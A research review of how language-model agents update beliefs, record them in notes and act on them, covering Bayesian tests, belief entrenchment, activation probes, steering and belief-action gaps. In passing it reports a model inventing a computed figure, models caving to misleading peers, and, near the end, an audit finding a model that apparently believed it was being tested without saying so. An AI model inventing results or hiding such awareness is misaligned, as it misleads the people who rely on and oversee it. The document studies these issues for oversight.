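By this measure, Gemini's honest attempt at an approximation is further from the truth than the invented simulation, even though inventing a simulation seems worse. Gemini gave zero probability to two classes that together had a 42% chance of being right. If an agent wrote those zeros in its notes and then followed Bayes' rule, no later experiment could raise either class's probability above zero.

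The invented figures are dangerous in a different way, because "0.847" looks the same in an agent's notes whether a program calculated it or a model made it up. *ABBEL* found the same weakness in DeepSeek R1, which drew conclusions from a guess it had never made. But Gemma 4 31B, given the same kind of problem, recognised that it couldn't run code and went straight to an approximation instead of inventing a figure.

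With Python, Gemini matched the exact agent's performance over full runs of the harder version, as well as in this example.

### Is separate belief software still necessary?

Filbry and colleagues conclude that a model with reasoning and suitable tools may no longer need the strict software that earlier researchers built around it. They tested this on BED-LLM, a system for playing Twenty Questions that Choudhury and colleagues published earlier in 2026. In BED-LLM, the model proposes animals and questions, and estimates the answer to each question for each animal. Software does everything else, treating all the remaining animals as equally likely and picking the question expected to give the most information.

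The alternative was a single prompt with instructions to list up to ten possible animals, think of up to ten questions, work out which was the most informative, and ask it. Three current open models identified the animal about as often with the prompt alone as with BED-LLM, and at some stages of the game more often. BED-LLM had been a clear improvement for the models that Choudhury and colleagues used, which were only a year or two older.

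This is good evidence that BED-LLM's particular restrictions are no longer needed, but weaker evidence against keeping the belief outside the model. BED-LLM's belief treats a likely animal and a barely possible one alike, so it is easier to match than an exact belief. And in the harder protein worlds, a program written by the model computed the correct probabilities. That makes a ready-made component like the Belief-State Engine less necessary, but ordinary software, not the model, still did the arithmetic.

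ProteinWorld also removes most of what makes updating difficult in practice. The prompt gives every likelihood, so the model never has to judge how probable a customer's remark would be if the charging port were loose. The list of classes is complete, so the truth can't be something unlisted, like the unsuspected coffee spill. Each run has only six experiments.

Most importantly for written beliefs, the model is given the original probabilities and all the results at every step, so it can work out its belief from scratch each time, and a mistake at one step needn't affect the next. An agent that has only its notes must start from its previous answer, including any mistakes in it. Filbry and colleagues did not test whether models can update accurately from a previous answer.

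Even correct class probabilities might not be enough for such an agent. In the harder example, both experiments depend on the same two hidden attributes, so the first result is evidence about the second even if the class is known. Gemini's program accounted for this by using the two results together. An agent that had recorded only four probabilities after the first experiment would have lost the information needed to do this.

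Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping explicit beliefs, but with lighter software that lets the model do the updating. The software would carry a belief from one conversation to the next, partly to keep the model coherent and partly so that people can inspect it. They leave building such a system to future work.

### When the model has to supply the likelihoods

Outside an invented world, the likelihoods usually have to come from the model. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) studied how well models' updates fit the models' own stated assumptions. According to Filbry and colleagues, Chen's group asked the model for its prior probabilities for four fixed hypotheses and for the likelihood of the evidence under each. The group then multiplied each prior by its likelihood and measured the KL divergence between the result and the belief the model reported,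 which they call the information processing gap.

The size of the gap depended on how the model took in the evidence. Some approaches produced almost exactly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a rule of thumb the model had learned. Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often gave better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' stated assumptions about the world are wrong.

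For example, suppose a model gives the laptop a 0.2 probability of liquid damage and a 0.8 probability of a loose port. The customer then mentions that the laptop first failed at breakfast. When asked for likelihoods, the model assigns this remark the same probability under either explanation, so by Bayes' rule nothing should change. But when asked directly what is wrong with the laptop, it raises the probability of liquid damage to 0.5, perhaps because its training text contains many stories about spilled coffee. The second answer is inconsistent with the likelihoods it gave, but may well be better.

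This is a problem for designs that take likelihoods from a language model and leave the updating to software. Applying Bayes' rule perfectly to poor likelihoods may give a worse result than the model's unaided judgment. The problem also limits what the Twenty Questions test can show, because a model can reason consistently from false assumptions.

A more accurate belief about a hidden cause may not lead to better predictions. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) compared seven models of 3 to 70 billion parameters with an exact Bayesian reasoner over several turns of evidence. The larger models were better at inferring the hidden quantities, but their predictions of what would happen next were not reliably better.

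### A test that doesn't need the right answer

For many questions, nobody can calculate the correct belief. Researchers can still check for one kind of mistake, because a rational agent should not be able to predict which way its own belief will move. If it expects to be more confident tomorrow, it already has a reason to be more confident today. In symbols,

E[ next belief | present belief ] = present belief

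A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The Tiger problem shows how it works. After one sound on the left, the correct belief that the tiger is there is 0.85. There is a 74.5% chance that the next sound will also come from the left, which would raise the belief to 0.97, and a 25.5% chance that it will come from the right, which would lower the belief to 0.50. The average is

0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.85

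so the possible rise and the possible fall cancel out. Now take a stubborn agent that also rises to 0.97 if the sounds agree but falls only to 0.80 if they conflict. Its average belief after the next sound is about 0.93. It can expect to become more certain before it has heard anything.

An agent can pass this test and still be wrong. One that stayed at 0.85 whatever it heard would pass perfectly.

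*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) looked for such predictable movement in models' reasoning. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned through forecasting questions, debates from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept academic papers. Another model read the reasoning and estimated at each step how strongly the reasoning model believed its position. The score is the slope of a line that predicts each change in belief from the belief before it. A rational reasoner should score zero, and a positive score means high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall.

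When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts and 0.10 for the forum debates. Telling the models to think critically made little difference overall. These scores are small, but they apply to every step of reasoning, so the effect can build up.

He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. A score above zero doesn't prove it, because a model that starts with a hesitant guess and then finds good reasons for it would also get one. The forecasts do suggest entrenchment, because higher scores went with less accurate predictions. At a score of 0.04, models typically did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. They found no such link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are themselves unreliable. The study covered only how models respond to their own reasoning,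 not to new observations.

An agent that rereads its notes also responds to its own earlier output. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, isolated this effect by having models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt. No new evidence arrives, so the average probability of each option should stay the same. With Llama 3.1 8B, these averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

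Two methods reduced the drift. One was to follow the question with a few "seed" answers that the model had given in separate, ordinary requests. The other was to train the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. Using both reduced the drift most.

A settled belief was not necessarily correct. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when it answered directly. When it answered repeatedly without seeds, the belief it settled on was right only 50% of the time. Five seeds brought accuracy back to 78%. Training and five seeds together gave 77% accuracy and better calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for direct answers. But calibration did not improve steadily as the drift shrank, and Kim and colleagues warn that their method stabilises false beliefs as well as true ones.

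A model that answers a question consistently may still abandon its answer under pressure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, collected 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, then switched to Jacob Palis because other agents in the conversation agreed on him.

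Disagreement from others is some evidence, so it might make a rational agent a little less sure, but a model that had given the same answer 30 times should need more than that to abandon it. Models were less likely to abandon a fact if they also knew related ones, such as other details of Viana's career. A misleading group of agents lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the facts with the most such support and by 28.8 points on those with the least.

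### Teaching a model to update

Models can also learn from examples how to update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) built a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the model picks one of three flights, then learns which one the customer wanted. Customers differ in how much they care about price, duration, number of stops and departure time, and the model has to work out these preferences from their choices.

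A program that applies Bayes' rule to all 624 possible sets of preferences recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and the best model, Llama 3 70B, went from 45% to 58%. People went from 39% to 47%. Telling the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did giving them 30 rounds instead of five.

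The researchers then trained three smaller models on recorded conversations. In one version of the training, the assistant in the recordings always chose the flight the customer wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, which often guessed wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | No extra training | Trained on correct choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
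|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A model can learn more from the program's guesses, even wrong ones, than from correct choices, because the guesses depend only on what the customer has done so far. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the customer wants, so a model trained on correct choices has to reproduce choices based on information it doesn't have.

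The skill carried over to other tasks. After training only on flights, Gemma improved from 37% to 66% at recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% at recommending real products from a shopping site. Nobody could easily write an exact Bayesian program for the shopping task, because customers might want almost anything. Training the model therefore has an advantage over keeping the belief in separate software, because such software works only where someone can specify the possibilities.

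Training also improved what the models wrote about their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues asked them to rate the customer's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a program choose flights based on the ratings. The trained models' ratings led to much better choices than the untrained models' did. The program also generally chose better flights from a model's ratings than the model did when recommending one directly, so the models were not making full use of beliefs they could put into words.

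When 500 real people acted as the customers, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve. According to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option, which is a decent guess for real travellers. The trained models kept improving and did better than the Bayesian program. The program assumes that people always choose according to their preferences, but the participants sometimes didn't.

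The models in the training experiment had at most 9 billion parameters, and Qiu and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which may need such training less. The models could also read every earlier choice in the conversation, so, as in ProteinWorld, they never had to update a belief from their own notes alone.

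## Do the words match what the model represents, and does the agent act on them?

A model can state a belief without making full use of it, as in Qiu and colleagues' flight experiments. It can also work something out but not record it in its notes. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to compare what an agent writes, what its activations contain and what it does.

### How a probe reads a belief

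As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. A probe is a formula that turns one of these lists into a guess about the environment. To build one for the Tiger problem, researchers would run the model on thousands of games, save its activations at the last token before it chooses an action, and record where the tiger really was. They would then look for a set of weights, one for each number in the list, that makes the weighted sum z high when the tiger is on the left and low when it is on the right. A standard function turns the sum into a probability:

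p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 1.73 gives 0.85 and a sum of 3.47 gives 0.97. The researchers then test the probe on games they did not use to build it. The model doesn't change, and it never receives the probe's output.

If the probe predicts well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but that doesn't prove that the model uses it. The prompt lists every sound, so the activations will carry some trace of them, and a probe might add up the sounds even if the model never does. A model that had added them up might still open whichever door the prompt mentions first. Researchers therefore also need to check that the model computed what the probe found, and that changing it changes what the model does.

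### Three games with hidden information

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) ran these checks on three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game.

In the matrix games, the model and an opponent choose A or B at the same time, and the prompt states how many points each combination earns. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. In a version of Kuhn poker, three copies of a model each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds without seeing one another's cards. In The Chameleon, four copies see the same list of 16 words. Three know which one is the secret word, and the fourth, the chameleon, does not. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who the chameleon is.

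The researchers built probes for five facts: the opponent's strategy and the Nash equilibrium in the matrix games, an opponent's card in poker, and the secret word and the chameleon's identity in the third game. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by being the only one to change. The model can calculate it from the payoffs in the prompt, so that probe tests a calculation rather than an inference from evidence.

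Every prompt contained the full record of the game and told the model to reply with only its action. In a separate request, the researchers gave the model the same record and asked directly about the hidden fact, such as which card the opponent most likely held. Here too, the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on four of the five facts. The answers were more accurate on the fifth, the secret word, but there the researchers used a cruder method in place of a trained probe, comparing the activations with the model's internal representation of each word. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers presented the matrix games as decisions by a chief executive and The Chameleon as a search for a corporate spy.

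A model's answers can also be less accurate than its internal representations because the model favors certain answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether proposed answers were valid and replied "yes" in all 1,200 trials, half of them wrongly. A probe on the same trials was right 89.8% of the time. Correcting for the model's preference for "yes" raised the accuracy of its own answers to 81.0%. Most of the gap therefore came from this preference, and a better way of asking could recover much of what the probe found.

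### Does the probe do the work itself?

The researchers train a probe on the correct answers, so it may measure what someone could infer from the activations rather than what the model has inferred. Sobotka and colleagues tested this by training an equally simple predictor on the facts stated in the prompt, such as the payoffs and past moves. If that predictor did as well as the probe, the activations might contain only a copy of the prompt.

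The probe did well on the Nash equilibrium and on a further question about the opponent's type, while the predictor did no better than chance. A weighted sum of the raw facts can't give either answer, so the model must have done some of the calculation. But the predictor did almost as well as the probe on the opponent's strategy, which is unsurprising because how often the opponent has played A so far is a good estimate of how often it plays A in general. The probe's success on that question is weak evidence that the model had formed a belief of its own.

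Another check measured how many examples a probe needs before it works, because a probe that has to learn the task itself should need many. The measure, called compression, is 1 if the activations don't help and higher if they let the probe learn the answer from fewer examples. For the opponent's type, compression was about 1 in the early layers of all three models. It peaked at 1.85 in a later layer of Llama and 1.82 in a later layer of Qwen, but at only 1.20 in gpt-oss. The opponent's type becomes easier for a probe to read as the prompt passes through the model's layers.

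Sobotka and colleagues accept that their probes may not capture whatever governs the model's choices. They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can extract just before the model acts, and separately ask whether the model uses it. This definition is reasonable for studying decisions, but it means that "the model believes X" in their results is shorthand for "X can be read easily from the model's activations".

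### Combining several steps

The models had more trouble when they had to combine inferences. In these matrix games, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the model had to work out which type it was playing against.

| Steps needed | How the two types differ | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How often they play A | Above 75% for the larger models |
| 2 | How often they play A in red rounds and in blue rounds | Below 65% |
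| 3 | Their payoffs, from which the model must work out how each would play | About the same or lower, sometimes near chance |

Guessing would be right half the time. The decline isn't just a limitation of simple probes, because a more complex probe that could detect less obvious patterns also became less accurate, as did the models' own answers.

The tasks also differ in how much the evidence reveals, and even a perfect reasoner could not always identify the type. But the evidence in the two-step task should reveal at least as much, because two strategies per type give two chances to tell the types apart. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, did better on two steps than on one. The open models' drop at two steps therefore looks like a failure to combine the evidence.

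In a version of the test where every prompt included the payoffs, Sobotka and colleagues measured how often a model chose the best action against the opponent's true type. The rate was lower at two steps than at one, but at three steps it rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, even though the type was hardest to decode there. They suggest that the models may have chosen an action directly from the past moves and payoffs, without identifying the type. If so, an agent may act well even when a probe can't decode the opponent's type.

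### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Researchers can also use probes to check whether an internal belief changes as it should, much like the checks on stated probabilities in the previous section. Sobotka and colleagues use the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), which Imran and colleagues introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025).

The coefficient compares two changes. Let b be the probability that the opponent is type 1, and let the odds be b / (1 − b). The first quantity is how far the model's belief moved after the latest round:

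actual change = log(new odds) − log(old odds)

The second is how far Bayes' rule says it should have moved:

correct change = log( chance of this move for type 1 / chance of this move for type 2 )

In one of the prompts, type 1 plays A 28% of the time and type 2 plays it 63% of the time. If the opponent plays A, the log odds of type 1 should change by log(0.28 / 0.63), or −0.81. An agent that began at 50% should now give type 1 a probability of 31%. If it moves only to 40%, the log odds change by −0.41, which is in the right direction but half the correct amount.

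The BCC is the correlation between the actual and correct changes across many games. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship. Correlation doesn't measure whether the changes are the right size, so an agent whose changes were always half the correct size would still have a BCC of 1. The researchers therefore also report the slope of the line that best fits the changes, which would be 0.5 for that agent and 1 for a correct one.

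In early rounds, the internal beliefs had a much higher BCC than the models' answers, but the coefficient fell over time for both. For internal beliefs, it had fallen below half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope in the matrix games began near 1 and then fell, so its beliefs responded too little to later evidence.

In poker and The Chameleon, nobody knows the true probability of a bet or a clue, so the researchers took those probabilities from the models, by asking how likely the model would be to make the same bet with each possible card. The BCC therefore measures consistency with the model's own assumptions, as Filbry and colleagues' Twenty Questions test does.

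These agents had the full record in every prompt, so rewriting notes didn't cause the decline. It could occur because the model tracks the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. Each new round changes that share less than the last one did, while the correct change in log odds stays the same size. The experiments don't test this explanation, but they do show that Llama's activations represent some rounds more clearly than others. In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to decode and those in the middle were the hardest, whereas a written tally would give every round the same weight.

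### From the belief to the action

Suppose that action A earns 3.7 points if the opponent also plays A and 9.1 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 8.5 and 4.2 in the same two cases. An agent that thinks the opponent plays A 28% of the time should expect about 7.6 points from A and 5.4 from B. Its best response to that belief is A, whether or not the belief is right.

Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation for 1,000 matrix games, using the beliefs they decoded from the models. For all three models, the best response would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. The same was true, with similar gaps, when they used the beliefs the models stated.

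The 95% figure makes the models look worse than they are. A model's "own play" means the probabilities it gives to the two actions. A model that gives the better action a probability of 0.9 still earns slightly less on average than a rule that always takes it, so that game counts towards the 95%. The amount lost is more informative. Llama's play achieved 34.4% of the difference in earnings between choosing at random and the best possible play, which is what it would earn by giving the better action a probability of about two-thirds. The best response to its decoded belief would have achieved about 97%.

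Very little of this loss depends on knowing the opponent. When payoffs are random, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games, so the agent needs no belief about the opponent to choose correctly in those games. In one of the example prompts, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's move, and A only 4.2 or 4.4. A player that ignored the record and assumed the opponent was equally likely to play A or B would cover about 87% of the distance to the best possible play. Llama fell far short of that, so its main problem in these games was failing to compare the payoffs in the prompt, rather than failing to apply a good belief about the opponent.

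A bias toward the letter A is part of the explanation. When the best response was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best response was B, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The bias was still toward A when the researchers listed B first.

To test whether the decoded belief affected the action, the researchers added a multiple of the probe's weights to the model's activations. This method, called steering, pushes the decoded belief in a chosen direction, for example towards a stronger card in the opponent's hand. They then compared the model's new choices with those it made when the opponent really had such a card. In the matrix games, steering brought the model's choices closer to the expected ones in about 70% of trials, where chance would be 50%. The result was about 50% for gpt-oss in poker, and steering had no clear effect in The Chameleon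 either. The decoded belief therefore influences the action somewhat in the matrix games, but the model may rely more on other information that the probe does not capture.

Writing the decoded belief in the prompt had a much stronger effect on the model's choices and weakened Llama's preference for the letter A. Yet the model's payoffs did not reliably improve in any of the games. This would be expected if the model had trouble comparing payoffs, since it still has to compare them when the belief is more explicit. Similarly, in Tang and colleagues' kitchen experiments, GPT-4.1 did badly when it had to plan from a full set of weighted hypotheses without the planner.

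### When the model can reason first

In the main experiments, the models could not write anything before answering. Most agents with written beliefs can, so the results may exaggerate how badly their notes reflect what the model represents. Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing first, and GPT-5.4 mini, which could not. Outsiders can't read these models' activations, so the tests covered only their answers and actions.

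The two reasoning models stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test and mostly lost the preference for one letter. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down its belief about the opponent's strategy before it chose. Both models' BCC still fell over the rounds, but more slowly.

Even without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini had almost no belief-action gap in games with two actions. A best response to its stated belief would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of them. With three actions, the figure rose to 28.1%. The large gap in the simplest games is therefore mostly a weakness of the older open models, though some of it returned when the games became slightly harder. This payoff comparison is reported only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for models that reason.

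### Splitting a bad decision in two

An agent can lose points because it acts against its belief or because its belief is too uncertain to support a good choice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two losses. In the earlier Tiger problem example, the agent has one decision left, gives a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and opens the right-hand door.

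| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left (0.85) | Reward if it is on the right (0.15) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right-hand door | 10 | −100 | −6.5 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Open the left-hand door | −100 | 10 | −83.5 |

An agent that knew where the tiger was would always earn 10, so the expected regret, or the average loss compared with that ideal, is 10 − (−6.5) = 16.5 points. It has two parts:

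expected regret = belief-action gap + value of knowing the state

16.5 = 5.5 + 11

The belief-action gap is the 5.5 points that the agent lost by not listening. The agent would gain the other 11 points, on average, if someone told it where the tiger was before it chose. An agent that listened would have a gap of zero but still lose those 11 points, even though it used its belief correctly.

Okcu and colleagues applied this to gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn in text on a 9 × 9 grid. The agent has to collect a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. It sees the whole grid at every step, so any uncertainty in its decoded belief comes from the model or the probe, not from a lack of evidence.

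The study covers 3,194 decisions. Before the model began to reason and again at the end of its reasoning, probes estimated the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The researchers compared each belief with the move the model made at that point. To get the move before reasoning, they made the model answer immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
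|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves agreed better with its decoded belief, but that belief was less precise. On grid states that the probes had not trained on, the probe's estimate of the agent's position was within one square of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the choice of move without making the position estimate more accurate. However, the later probe may be less accurate because it uses the last three tokens of the reasoning, where the activations may have more to do with the chosen move than with the map.

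The fall in the belief-action gap is less certain than it looks. In the Tiger problem, the value of each outcome is known. In the maze, the researchers had to estimate how much the model valued each position by finding values that would explain its moves, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. On positions not used to fit them, the estimated values correctly predicted only 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards. Random guessing among the four possible moves would be right 25% of the time.

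A model of the agent's preferences that predicts fewer than half of its moves is a poor standard for judging which moves contradict those preferences. A move that appears to contradict the agent's belief may contradict only a bad estimate of what the agent wants. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The values fitted after reasoning explained the moves better, which alone could reduce the measured gap. Changing one setting of the method did not reverse the result, but that check does not remove this problem.

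The activations contained enough information to predict good moves. In a separate experiment in a four-room maze, the researchers fitted one value model to the agent's own moves and another of the same kind to the best moves. Accuracy was 45.4% for the agent's moves and 96.0% for the best moves. As with other probes, the higher accuracy could partly reflect what the value model learned from the correct answers.

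### Correct statements, wrong moves

Okcu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, which doesn't depend on probes or estimated values. They examined three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall or other obstacle. When they asked the model about the same grid, it correctly answered in all three cases that the chosen direction was blocked.

The three cases were picked because the agent had failed, so they don't show how often this happens. The researchers also asked the question in a separate request, and the question itself may have drawn the model's attention to the obstacle. So the model could recognise the obstacle when asked, but it may not have done so while it was choosing what to do.

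In this maze, the model's answers were more accurate than the probes, the reverse of the result in the games. On 15 grids, it answered correctly about every neighbouring square, while the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The model could read the answer from the prompt, whereas in the games the models had to infer an opponent's hidden card without writing anything down. The accuracy of a model's answers therefore depends heavily on how much inference the question requires.

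To track how the choice formed, the researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a move each time. The probability of the move it finally made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the model clearly stated a choice in its reasoning, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

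The model's reports about the grid rarely changed when its preferred move did. In a smaller set of decisions that also had reports, the preferred move changed 682 times. At least one of six reported facts changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six reports stayed correct.

But the six facts covered only whether each of the four neighbouring squares was a wall, whether the agent had the key and whether the door was open. An agent can get all of them right and still choose a bad route, because the best move depends on a path through the whole maze. Many of these errors may be failures of planning, which a better description of the agent's surroundings would not prevent.

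### Text changes the action more than activations do

Okcu and colleagues then altered the model's reasoning to see what controlled its choice. They took the prompt from one decision and added the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the added reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move.

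Adding a single sentence often changed the model's choice. The researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move, introduced as if the model had looked at the grid again. The model switched to that move every time when the probability of its eventual choice was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

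Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a probe could predict quite well how decisive the model was. Pushing the activations towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations at that layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases. The researchers note that other edits might work better. Still, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the edits' small effect supports distinguishing information that a probe can read from information that controls the action.

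The added sentence recommended a move, which a belief about the environment normally doesn't do, so its effect doesn't show how strongly an agent will respond to an ordinary note. The games provide closer evidence, because there the researchers added a belief about the opponent and the model's choices changed a great deal. Similarly, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* that models writing formal plans treated probabilities in the prompt almost as facts.

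### Reading an agent's notes

People who read an agent's notes to find out why it acted need to know what else the agent could see. If the agent acts only on a written belief, anything it learned earlier can influence its choice only through that text. An agent that also sees its full history can bypass its notes, as DeepSeek R1 did when it worked out the Wordle position again from that history. Such an agent's notes may be accurate but have little to do with what it does next.

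A supervisor can test whether an agent acts on its notes by changing them and running the step again. If a support agent's notes say that the laptop's charger is faulty, the supervisor can change them to say that the charger works and see whether the agent still recommends a new one. If it does, the recommendation came from something else. If it doesn't, the note influences the action, and a mistake in the note could do damage. The test doesn't require access to activations, so it also works on commercial models.

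Comparing an agent's notes with its actions can reveal mistakes even when nobody knows the truth. An agent that writes "the charger works on another laptop" and then recommends a new charger has made a mistake, whatever the real fault is. Better notes would not fix this, but it might help to have the agent compare its options in writing or hand the choice to a planner, as Tru-POMDP does.

Asking an agent what it believes can also give some warning of a mistake. Okcu and colleagues tried to predict when a model that currently preferred a good move would switch to a bad one within the next three sentences. They measured average precision, for which random guessing would score about 0.07. Predictions based on the model's current choice and confidence scored 0.27, and adding its reports about the grid raised the score modestly, to 0.33. Getting those reports required asking the model separate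 questions, which took extra computation.

Written accounts may become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic is increasingly concerned that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

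*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which translates activations into text. One language model describes a set of activations, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which fact to look for, as they do with a probe. When they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model seemed to believe that it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. But the training doesn't directly reward the description for being faithful. Anyone who uses the tool to check an agent's notes is therefore comparing two pieces of model-written text, either of which could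 be wrong.
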